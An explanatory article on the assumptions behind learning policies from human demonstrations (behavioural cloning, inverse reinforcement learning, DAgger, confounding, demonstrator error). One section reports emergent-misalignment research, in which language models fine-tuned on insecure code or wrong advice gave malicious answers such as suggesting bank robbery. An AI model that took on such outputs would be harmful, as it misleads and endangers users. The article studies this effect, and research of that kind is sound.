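# Normative assumptions in learning policies from human demonstrations

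## What is learned from a demonstration, and what is a normative assumption?

In machine learning, learning from human conduct means recording what people do, or asking them which of two results they prefer, and fitting a program to the records instead of writing out the rules a machine should follow. Engineers use these methods for robots, chatbots and programs that operate a desktop computer. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), the main alternative is to write a numerical score for the robot to maximise. Such scores are hard to write well, and a robot can exploit a bad one in ways nobody intended. Showing the robot the task is often easier than writing a score, and safer than letting the robot experiment.

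A recording of what someone did doesn't show what they were trying to achieve or whether their actions were worth taking. Anyone who trains a machine on it has to assume something about both, often without noticing.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a driver's car logs 100 trips along the same empty road. The log records only that the driver exceeded the speed limit on 70 trips and kept to it on the other 30.

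The *state* is the situation as the learner represents it at the moment of choice. Here it is the same empty road each time. The *action* is what the driver does in that state, either speeding or keeping to the limit. A *demonstration* is a record of states and actions, and the person who produced it is the *demonstrator*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. "Always keep to the limit" and "speed with probability 0.7" are both policies.

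A *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state and represents what an agent is trying to achieve. Most tasks take many steps, and the *return* adds up their rewards as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. If each of the driver's trips involves a single decision, a trip's return is the reward for that decision.

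*Regret* is the amount of return a policy loses compared with the best policy for the same reward function. In the notation of Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, slightly simplified,

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under R and V\*(R) is the highest expected return any policy can reach. Suppose R gives 1 to a trip within the limit and 0 to a trip above it. The best policy never speeds, and a policy that speeds 70 per cent of the time has a regret of 0.7 per trip. Swap the two numbers and the regret of the same policy falls to 0.3. The log is identical in both cases. Regret only has a value once somebody has supplied a reward function, and the log does not include one.

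### Three routes from conduct to a policy

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, with no model of goals. Gammelli and colleagues describe the method as collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy (such as a neural network) and a measure of mismatch between its actions and the demonstrator's, and then adjusting the policy until the mismatch is small. A common measure is the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs, which is large when the policy gives a low probability to the demonstrator's actions. This measure does not account for whether those actions succeeded, so a close fit at best makes the policy resemble the demonstrator, however well or badly the demonstrator acted.

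Learning from demonstrations is still the dominant way to train robots in 2026, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which tests a general-purpose OpenAI model as a robot controller. The standard way to collect demonstrations is *teleoperation*, which Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot*. A person uses controls to move a robot through a task such as folding a shirt, while cameras and sensors record the scene and the robot's position. In training, the model receives one moment of the recording and predicts the next movement, for instance as a set of joint angles. It is then adjusted so that its prediction is closer to what the operator did. According to Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot model π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of teleoperation, while the more recent GR00T N1.7 draws on 20,000 hours of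 video filmed from a person's own viewpoint. Ordinary video contains no motor commands, so some models learn an intermediate code for the movements on film, which a small extra network translates into robot actions.

*Supervised fine-tuning* applies much the same procedure to language models. Developers collect prompts x with expert-written responses y and train the model to minimise the average of −log π(y | x). The prompt corresponds to the state and the response to the action. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as imitation of expert behaviour, closely related to behavioural cloning, and notes that it depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

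*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes many computer-use agents, which look at a screen and then click and type, that begin by cloning human demonstrations or scripted runs. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Because human recordings are expensive, developers also use other sources, and *CUA-Master* (2026) lists traces of real use, videos, web tutorials and tasks generated by software. In *OS-Wizard* (2026), an automated system guided by tutorials explored specialised desktop programs and collected 10,900 runs that passed automatic checks. The demonstrator is therefore sometimes another machine, though somebody still chose the goals and the checks.

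*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour and then looks for a policy that maximises it. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate how this differs from copying actions with a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. If the robot copies the expert's turns, it can fail at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it infers that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan its own route. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people can interpret a learned reward function, and that it lets a machine outperform the people it learned from.

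Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) requires a *behavioural model*, an assumed link from what a person wants to what they do. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest one, that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for some unknown reward function. A popular softer version, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely but not certain. IRL is a natural choice when researchers want to know the reward function itself. Transport research is one such field, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews the use of IRL there to study the routes and daily activities people choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects IRL with economists' models of choices made over time, and treats a person's beliefs as something to infer alongside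 their preferences.

In *preference learning*, a person chooses between two options, such as two robot runs or two chatbot answers, instead of demonstrating the task. The method uses many such choices either to infer a reward function that scores the preferred kind of option higher, or to adjust the policy directly so that this kind becomes more likely. For language models, this commonly comes after supervised fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues describe a sequence in which the model first imitates and then optimises a reward signal derived from human or automated preference feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two Claude models lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers.

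### Descriptive and normative assumptions

Some of the assumptions behind these methods are *descriptive*, meaning that they are about how people act. For example, a method may assume that a teleoperator's slips are random rather than always to the left, or that drivers speed more when they are late. These assumptions may be false, but we know what kind of observation would count against them.

Others are *normative*, meaning that they concern what a person really wants, what counts as that person's error, or what is worth doing. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term for assumptions about the reward function, or about the link between reward and behaviour, "that cannot be deduced from observations". They prove that a policy alone does not determine the reward function behind it, and they present this as an instance of David Hume's point that what ought to be cannot be deduced from what is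 without a further premise.

Everyday words often combine both kinds of claim. Suppose someone says that a driver "sped by mistake". The descriptive claim is that the driver believed the car was going slower than it was. The normative claim, in the sense above, is that the driver's real aim was to keep to the limit and that speeding departed from it. Someone who thought the driver wanted to go fast would agree that the driver misjudged the speed, but would call the result a lucky accident.

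Deciding what a person wants can require a normative assumption, even though it looks like a purely psychological question. Asking the person helps, because it provides evidence that a log of actions lacks. But if a driver says on Sunday that they want to stop speeding and then speeds on Monday, someone has to decide whether the statement or the driving shows what the driver wants, and more evidence of the same kind will not settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people make such decisions about one another all the time, call each other irrational, and often agree in their verdicts. Since behaviour alone could not have produced that agreement, they conclude that people must share normative assumptions. A machine does not have these assumptions unless someone supplies them.

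Normative assumptions also enter when somebody chooses the data, before any mathematics is done. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the teleoperation data that companies collect is useful for training, so somebody has to discard the rest. Kadam and Parsa describe newer robot models that also learn from failed attempts, because the training data indicate how good each attempt or action was. Labelling an attempt a failure applies a standard of success that is not in the recording. With a glass of water, that standard is obvious enough to go unnoticed. With written answers to questions about medicine or politics, it is much easier to dispute whose responses count as expert. Anthropic is open about at least part of its standard. It says that the training after the initial, general stage aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution, which outsiders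 can read and disagree with.

### Competence, stability and goodness

Imitation learning, in the words of Gammelli and colleagues, assumes that the expert provides "optimal, or at least good, behavior". "Good" could mean skilful by the expert's own lights, or it could mean worth having in the world. For a textbook robot stacking boxes the two coincide. They come apart often enough that it pays to separate three assumptions:

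- *Competence*: the demonstrator's actions serve the demonstrator's own aims, perhaps with random error.
- *Stability*: those aims are the same across the period and the contexts observed, and are still the same later, when the machine acts.
- *Goodness*: the demonstrator's conduct is worth reproducing, or the demonstrator's aims are worth serving.

Competence can fail even when the demonstrator's aim is good. For example, a teleoperator may be trying to pour water from a pitcher into a glass with a pair of robot arms. Operators often get no sense of touch from the object they are handling, a drawback Potter mentions, and this one regularly spills. The aim is the same on every attempt and is worth serving, so goodness holds for the aim, but nobody would want a robot to reproduce the spills.

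In real datasets, the demonstrators' skill is seldom the only thing that affects what a model learns. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, took a computer-use model that completed 26.3 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic desktop work, and trained it further on AgentNet, a public collection of 22,500 human demonstrations. Its success rate fell to between 8 and 10 per cent. When they instead used 93,000 runs that another AI model had produced, the rate rose to 45.0 per cent. They attribute the drop to three features of AgentNet together: the tasks were too alike, they included no complex work across several applications, and the crowd-sourced demonstrations were noisy. Only the noise relates to the demonstrators' competence, so perfectly skilled people demonstrating the same narrow tasks might also have made the model worse.

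To see how stability can fail, suppose someone teaches a household robot to make their tea with two sugars. The preference is harmless, and they demonstrate it well every morning for a month. In the spring they give up sugar. The recordings were accurate when they were made, but the robot now makes tea its owner doesn't want. Stability can also fail within the recordings if the owner takes sugar at breakfast but not in the evening and the log omits the time of day.

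With a skilled fraudster, only the assumption of goodness fails. The fraudster sends false invoices from a desktop computer, rarely makes mistakes, and has wanted the same thing for years. Screen recordings of the fraud would be excellent training data by every technical measure. A policy cloned from them would send convincing false invoices, and an IRL system that correctly inferred the fraudster's aims might find a more profitable way to achieve them.

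### What the driver's trips leave open

The 100 trips are compatible with the failure of any of these assumptions, and with the truth of all three.

If the driver misreads the speedometer or does not know the limit on this road, some of the 70 fast trips may be errors by the driver's own standard. Equally, the driver may read the speedometer perfectly and like to drive fast, and the 30 slow trips may be lapses caused by daydreaming. A dashboard camera could show where the driver was looking, but not which speed the driver was aiming for.

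A count of 70 fast trips and 30 slow ones also doesn't show when the trips took place or whether the driver later regretted the fast ones. The slow trips might be scattered at random, or they might be the most recent 30, taken after a fine or the birth of a child. If the driver's outlook did change, learning from the whole log requires a reason to favor the earlier outlook or the later one.

The speeding may also endanger others. No other car is in sight, but there could still be a cyclist beyond the bend or a passenger in the back seat. Engineers could estimate that risk from crash records. Observing another 100 trips would not settle how much risk a few saved minutes can justify, or whether a machine should accept this driver's answer to that question.

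## Does behavioural cloning presume that the demonstrations are good?

A policy cloned from the driver's 100 trips will exceed the speed limit on about 70 per cent of its own trips, whether the driver sped by mistake, for pleasure or to get someone to hospital. Textbooks often say that cloning assumes a good demonstrator. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes that cloning "operates under the assumption that the expert acts optimally". *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) describes imitation learning in general as assuming a near-optimal expert. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse behavioural cloning for a demonstrator who follows "an arbitrary policy" and need not be optimal. Both descriptions can be right, because an engineer can train a policy without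 assuming that the demonstrator is good, but may need that assumption to expect the policy to be useful.

### The training objective

Minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs is the same as maximising the sum of log π(a | s), and no term in that sum measures how good the action is.

In the driver's case, the only number to learn is p, the probability of speeding, and the sum is 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p). Its slope, 70/p − 30/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7. An ambulance driver who sped on 70 trips for good reason and a street racer who did so for fun would produce the same sum, and therefore the same clone.

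The choice of how to turn the learned probabilities into actions can still introduce a normative assumption after training. A clone that samples its action from these probabilities speeds on 70 per cent of trips, while one that always takes the most probable action speeds on every trip. Switching from sampling to the most probable action raises regret from 0.7 to 1 per trip under the reward function that favours keeping to the limit, and lowers it from 0.3 to 0 under the opposite reward function. The switch makes sense if the 30 slow trips were slips by someone who meant to go fast, but that is a competence assumption that cannot be confirmed from the log.

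### The guarantee and what it is relative to

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the standard result about how well a clone performs. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so that the return lies between 0 and T. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. The clone's expected return then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

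1. As long as the clone has made the same choices as the demonstrator, it is in the kind of state where ε describes its error rate. Over T steps, the probability that it departs from the demonstrator at some point is at most Tε.
2. After the first departure, the clone may be in a state that no demonstration covers. In the worst case it does everything wrong from then on and loses 1 per step, or at most T in total.
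3. The expected loss is therefore at most Tε × T.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the clone has at most a 10 per cent chance of departing from the demonstrator, and a departure can increase the loss by up to 100. The expected loss is therefore at most 10 out of a possible 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be at most 0.1.

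The bound is tight. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the clone's expected cost is (1 − Tε)J + T²ε, where J is the demonstrator's cost. The clone incurs this cost if it ruins the entire run with probability Tε and otherwise matches the demonstrator. With an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, for example, it could go wrong at the first step in one run out of ten and at no other step. Skilled demonstrators can make this problem worse. A good driver seldom drifts onto the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back from it.

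The guarantee compares the clone only with the demonstrator. Ross and Bagnell's theorem, as Ross and colleagues restate it, also holds for any cost function with values between 0 and 1, including ones that the learner never observes, such as harm to other people. Suppose an auditor scores the harm of each of 100 steps taken by the skilled fraudster who sends false invoices, for an expected total of 80. With the same error rate as before, the clone's expected harm is at most 90. The theorem applies equally to the reversed score, one minus harm, so the clone's expected harm is also at least 70. The same guarantee that reassures someone who clones a surgeon therefore implies that the fraudster's clone will defraud people nearly as well as the fraudster does.

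"Any cost function" here covers only standards that score each step by the situation and the action and then add up the scores. A standard that depends on who acts, such as one that requires a licensed doctor to make a decision, does not carry over from a person to a machine. The scores must also fit between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for a fatal crash, an everyday inconvenience has to be a minute fraction, and a permitted loss of 10 is equivalent to ten fatal crashes.

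### Corrections from the demonstrator, and longer tasks

To reduce compounding errors, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with an ordinary clone and lets it act. For each state the clone reached, the demonstrator then gives the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these states and actions to the data, trains a new policy on the combined data, and repeats. In tests on a 3D racing game with a human demonstrator and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as demonstrator, DAgger did better than plain cloning.

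If a policy has error rate ε on the states it visits itself, its loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the demonstrator can always recover with an added loss of at most 2, the earlier figures give a loss of at most 0.2 instead of 10.

DAgger does not check whether the demonstrator's corrections are good, but the wording of the request matters when the demonstrator is human. Santana describes the expert's job as saying what "should have been done instead", whereas the formal algorithm uses the action that the demonstrator's own policy would take. The driver might well answer "keep to the limit" when asked what one should do, but speed when driving. Adding such answers to the original trips would mix two policies in the dataset. The algorithm also assumes a single answer for each state, but a person who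 speeds on 70 trips out of 100 does not have one.

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic growth in T as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues revised this picture by comparing whole runs of the clone and the demonstrator instead of adding up errors step by step. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's shortfall is at most

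8R log(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible return, n is the number of demonstrations and N is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task matters only through R, provided that the candidates include the demonstrator's own policy and apply shared parameters throughout the task, as nearly all modern systems do. In that setting, asking the demonstrator for corrections brings no general improvement. The older calculation had overstated the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of up to T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the clone's shortfall. They still expect corrections to help in practice, for instance when no candidate policy matches the demonstrator exactly.

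The driver does not always do the same thing in the same situation, and such demonstrators are harder to copy. Halving the bound can then take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice. If every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

The demonstrator's quality does matter here, because the extra difficulty depends on how much the demonstrator's varying actions differ in value. It disappears if the demonstrator varies only between equally good actions. Schapire (2010), in *A reduction from apprenticeship learning to classification*, had similarly found that a clone with error rate ε falls short of the expert by an amount of order √ε in general, but only of order ε if the expert is close to optimal. If ε is 0.01, these amounts are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. A near-optimal expert is therefore easier to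 imitate, but so is a bad demonstrator who is perfectly consistent, according to the analysis of Foster and colleagues.

### Where the assumption of goodness enters

The case for saying that cloning itself does not presume good demonstrations can be set out in four steps:

- The clone acts much as the demonstrator does in the situations it meets.
- Two policies that act alike in the same situations get about the same results, by any standard that scores situations and actions.
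- So the clone does about as well, or as badly, as the demonstrator by any such standard.
- Anyone who expects good results from the clone must therefore believe that the demonstrator's results are good.

On this argument, the people who select the data and deploy the cloned policy assume that the demonstrations are good. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, call this assumption an "expectation (or rather hope)" that imitating a near-optimal expert will give satisfactory performance.

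Some people clone conduct that they would not want reproduced outside a test. A bank could clone a fraudster's behaviour from screen recordings to test its fraud detection, and a road designer could clone speeding drivers to simulate traffic at a new crossing. Both would use the same objective and rely on the same guarantee as someone building a self-driving car, and neither would be misusing the method. Santana's statement about optimal experts is best read as a condition for wanting the clone to do the task. Santana also points out that human demonstrators hesitate and overshoot turns, so even perfect imitation can lead to poor performance.

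One could object that nobody trains a policy with the objective alone. Developers also discard bad recordings and decide when to stop training, and if these steps are part of the method, then the method does contain a standard of goodness. There is good evidence that they are part of the practice. Ross and colleagues describe imitation learning as using "expert demonstrations of good behavior".

The choice of when to stop training also supports the objection. A rule that required no view about success would stop when the policy best predicts held-out demonstrations. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) found that on two simulated robot tasks, policies from the point of lowest held-out error succeeded much less often than policies trained for longer, even though the longer training increased that error. An engineer who wants a working robot therefore has reason to choose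 the stopping point by success rate, which requires someone to define success.

The objection is right about what engineers do. If "behavioural cloning" means the entire practice, it usually presumes that the selected demonstrations are good. But that presumption comes from the choice of recordings and the test of success, since the training formula is the same whether the demonstrations are good or bad. Finding out whose standards a cloned system serves therefore requires asking which recordings its developers discarded and what they counted as success.

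The formula does involve one choice of priorities. It gives each recorded moment equal weight, so when a policy cannot fit every situation, common situations count for more than rare ones, regardless of what is at stake. For example, ten thousand moments on a straight road can outweigh a single moment with a child at the kerb. Developers who leave the weights equal accept this priority, perhaps without considering it.

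### Good demonstrations, bad clones

The argument above assumes that the clone acts much as the demonstrator does. This depends on conditions on information and data that are easy to confuse with the quality of the demonstrations. All of these conditions can fail even when the demonstrator is excellent.

One such fact is whether the learner sees what the demonstrator saw. Zhang and colleagues consider highway footage filmed by drones, which shows the positions and speeds of cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver uses to decide whether to accelerate. In their simplified version, every variable has two values, and the driver uses both the traffic situation and the light to choose correctly every time, earning a reward of 1. The light is equally likely to be on or off in each traffic situation, so the driver's choices look random without it. A perfect clone of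 the recorded behaviour therefore chooses at random, and its expected reward is 0.5. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a similar example with car horns, which a driver hears but a purely visual dataset omits.

The 70 fast trips might have the same explanation. Suppose speeding on this road is harmless when it is dry and dangerous when it is icy, and the driver speeds only when it is dry. The driver then drives safely on every trip, but if the log omits the weather, the clone will speed on 70 per cent of icy days.

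Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning reproduces the expert's results when the learner receives everything that influenced the expert's choice. Missing information is also harmless if it affected the choice but has no separate effect on the result. For example, if a driver speeds in certain moods, but mood doesn't otherwise affect the danger, the clone can ignore mood and still match the driver's average results. If the log omits the weather, which affects both the choice and the danger, no policy learned from the log is guaranteed to match the driver. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, include a condition of this kind in a general theory of learning from cause and effect. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, uses the earlier part of each run to recover some of what the records omit.

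Extra information can also mislead a clone. In an example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), a light on a car's dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts a few moments, so the light predicts the driver's next action well, both in the training data and in held-out recordings. A clone may therefore learn to brake when the light is already on, as *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains. When the clone drives by itself, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone may never start braking.

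The recordings must also cover the demonstrator's actions, including rare ones. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that a clone can give zero probability to an action that its demonstrator sometimes takes. Suppose a driver slows down for a concealed farm gate on one trip in 50, and the log contains 20 trips. The chance that the driver slows down on none of those trips is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three. If none does include it, a clone that copies the observed frequencies will never slow down there.

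This matters most when developers use the clone as a starting point for reinforcement learning. That training typically works by trying the clone's actions and strengthening those that earn reward, so it cannot strengthen an action the clone never tries. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct cases in which, with too few demonstrations, at least half of all possible datasets leave the clone unable to match its demonstrator even after such training. They propose spreading the policy's probability more widely where demonstrations are scarce. On simulated and real robot tasks, this made later reinforcement learning more effective without making the initial policy worse. The method restores rare actions whether they are good or bad, so it could also bring back a driver's occasional dangerous swerve.

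Cloning can also fail by averaging the demonstrations. For continuous actions such as steering angles, policies are commonly trained to minimise the squared distance between their action and the demonstrator's, and the single action that does this is the mean. If half the demonstrators steer left around a tree and half steer right, the policy drives straight into the tree. The same problem would arise with the driver's log if it recorded speeds. If the limit were 100 km/h and the driver made 70 trips at 110 and 30 at 90, the clone would drive at the mean of 104, breaking the limit on every trip at a speed the driver never chose. Policies that represent a range of possible actions can avoid this. According to Park and Levine, methods of that type, which turn random noise into actions, are now the most popular in robot cloning.

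But they do not make cloning predictable. Park and Levine built 28 simulated robot tasks with scripted demonstrators. As in human recordings, the movements stay within narrow paths, follow plans that extend over time, and solve the same task in many different ways. This setup reproduced, under controlled conditions, several oddities that engineers had reported from real robots. On two tasks, policies trained on 30,000 or 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source, and making the network four times larger did not remove the effect.

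On two tasks, policies that chose one movement at a time from the current state failed almost completely, even with an unlimited supply of new demonstrations. Policies that committed to 25 movements at once, about half a second of action, did far better. Part of the reason seems to be that the demonstrator is following a plan that can't be inferred from the current state. When Park and Levine made the scripted demonstrator choose a new plan at every step, the gap between the two kinds of policy shrank but did not disappear. Giving the policy a record of recent states, which should have helped it infer the plan, improved its predictions of the demonstrator's movements but made it worse at the task.

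Policies that received identical information in different units, with some of the numbers multiplied by 10 or by 0.1, predicted the demonstrations about equally well but differed greatly in how often they succeeded. Park and Levine trace this difference to how the policies behave in states that the demonstrations did not contain. They leave several of the effects unexplained, and their demonstrators are programs that only approximate human behaviour. Still, an engineer cannot conclude from a clone's failure that the demonstrators were bad at the task.

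## What happens when the demonstrators make mistakes?

To learn how demonstrators' mistakes affect a cloned policy, researchers have to vary the demonstrators' skill while keeping the task, robot and training procedure the same. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this with two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced people, who remotely steered simulated robot arms and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. When the arm had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod, policies cloned from the experienced pair succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.3 per cent for the adequate pair and 22.0 per cent for the inexperienced pair. In an easier task, moving a drinks can between bins, the rates were 83.3, 72.0 and 56.7 per cent.

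Adding the inexperienced pair's recordings to the experienced pair's lowered the success rate of plain cloning on the nut task from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent, but raised that of a policy with a memory of earlier moments in the run from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent. A plausible explanation for the improvement is that clumsy operators reach awkward positions that skilled operators avoid, so their recordings contain more examples of getting out of them.

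A robot can also copy habits that are not mistakes for the person who has them. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) taught a low-cost arm to put a green ball in a basket. The recordings began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. One type of policy trained on these recordings failed to start moving in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the pauses, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. Two other types trained on the uncut recordings always started, so the effect of the pause depended on the learner as well as the operator. The pause did not hinder the operator, who was competent by the definition used here.

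Demonstrating a task well for a robot is therefore partly a separate skill from doing it well. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), novices learned this skill through training and kept it for two months, and the robots they taught succeeded more often than robots taught by untrained novices. People's impressions of quality are an imperfect guide to which recordings to keep. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), selecting higher-quality demonstrations helped on some tasks but hurt on another, where those demonstrations taught the robot a brittle strategy.

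### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose n operators are trying to release an object at the same point. Each misses by a shared amount b plus an independent random amount with mean zero and variance σ². A policy that minimises squared error learns the average of their release points, and the expected squared miss of that average is

b² + σ²/n.

Averaging over more operators reduces their random errors but not the errors they share. If the random misses are typically 2 cm, averaging 100 operators reduces them to 0.2 cm. If a badly placed camera also makes everyone release the object 3 cm too far left, averaging doesn't remove that error.

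*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compares two kinds of error in a simple simulator where an arm carries an object to a goal. In one test, 40 per cent of the demonstrations were shaky, cut short or looped back on themselves. Policies trained on this mixture succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time, against 72.0 per cent with clean data. In the other test, 40 per cent of the demonstrations dropped the object on the way, and policies succeeded 36.0 per cent of the time, against 62.7 per cent with clean data. Bedi explains the results by arguing that shaking averages out while a specific wrong action does not. Each condition had only three training runs, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

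Automatic filtering helped much more with the first kind of flaw. A program that looks for outliers in the arm's commands identified the flawed demonstrations almost perfectly in the first test, and removing them raised success to 71.3 per cent. The same program did no better than chance at finding the dropped objects. A method that compared the arm's whole path with similar demonstrations found many of the drops, but raised success only to 48.0 per cent. Such filters also depend on most demonstrations being right, because if most share an error, the correct ones look unusual.

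### When bad examples cause wider misconduct

In language models, flawed examples can change behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and found a stronger version after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect. In sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was wrong.

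The guarantees for behavioural cloning compare the clone with the demonstrator in situations like those in the training data, so they do not cover how a model fine-tuned on wrong car advice answers other questions. Such advice could come from someone ignorant, joking or malicious, and the examples alone do not show which. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that the model's original training had linked to morally questionable characters. Strengthening one of these patterns in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. They argue that fine-tuning strengthens such a pattern because this makes the bad advice more probable, and that the character's other behaviour comes with it.

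There is much less evidence that ordinary human mistakes have this effect. The bad advice in these experiments came from language models that researchers had instructed to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four open models on bad advice written by a language model, and the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. When they trained three of these models on human-written web pages about villains, domination and similar themes, the rate never exceeded 4.6 per cent, and at that level about a third of the answers were incoherent. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model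 wrote from the same pages raised the rate to as much as 10.8 per cent, with few incoherent answers. The researchers leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing caused the increase.

The composition of the training data matters too. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became notably misaligned. Wang and colleagues reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore a misaligned model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly fast recovery in a different model, but the recovery largely disappeared when they shortened the good answers to match the bad ones. The existing experiments therefore give reason to worry about concentrated, systematically wrong examples, but little reason to expect wider misconduct from a few human mistakes in a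 large dataset.

### Outvoting the demonstrators' errors

A clone can sometimes perform better than everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on human games, limiting one to players rated up to 1,000 and another to players rated up to 1,300. Both models reached a rating of about 1,500 when they nearly always played their most probable move.

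A perfect clone of a group that samples moves from the learned probabilities chooses like a member drawn at random. Its expected result is therefore the group's average, which cannot be higher than the best member's result. A clone that always takes the most probable move can do better, because this works like a vote among the players. Suppose each player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random from six others, each with probability 10 per cent. The sampling clone also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, while the voting clone always finds it. Any shared error lowers the sampling clone's expected result, but the voting clone fails only when the error is the most common choice. If half the players fall for the same trap and 40 per cent find the best move, the voting clone makes that mistake every time.

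The model trained only on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random blunders, but that the same is not true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. In common positions, moves did vary less in the higher-rated data, so a vote had less to correct.

A driver's log doesn't come with a definition of good driving, the way chess comes with rules that define winning. So if a vote among the logged actions selects speeding, it may be discarding either errors or good choices.

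### Rankings, estimates of skill and labels of success

Ranked demonstrations give a learner a direction in which to improve. In T-REX, a method published by Brown and colleagues in 2019, the learner receives imperfect demonstrations in order of quality and fits a reward function that scores the better ones higher. A standard formula for this sets the probability that demonstration i ranks above demonstration j at

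exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)),

where Rᵢ is the total reward of demonstration i. A policy that maximises the fitted reward can continue the trend beyond the best demonstration. If a road-safety officer ranks trips at 90 km/h above trips at 100, and those above trips at 110, the fitted reward may favour driving more slowly still, perhaps absurdly so. A passenger in a hurry could rank the same trips the other way. In both cases the ranking decides the direction, however often the driver sped.

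D-REX, a follow-up method, creates the ranking automatically. It adds increasing amounts of random noise to a policy cloned from the demonstrations and assumes that noisier runs are worse. This is reasonable if the demonstrator is good at something worth doing. But if the demonstrator were committing fraud, noise would make the cloned policy worse at fraud, and the ranking would favour the most competent fraud.

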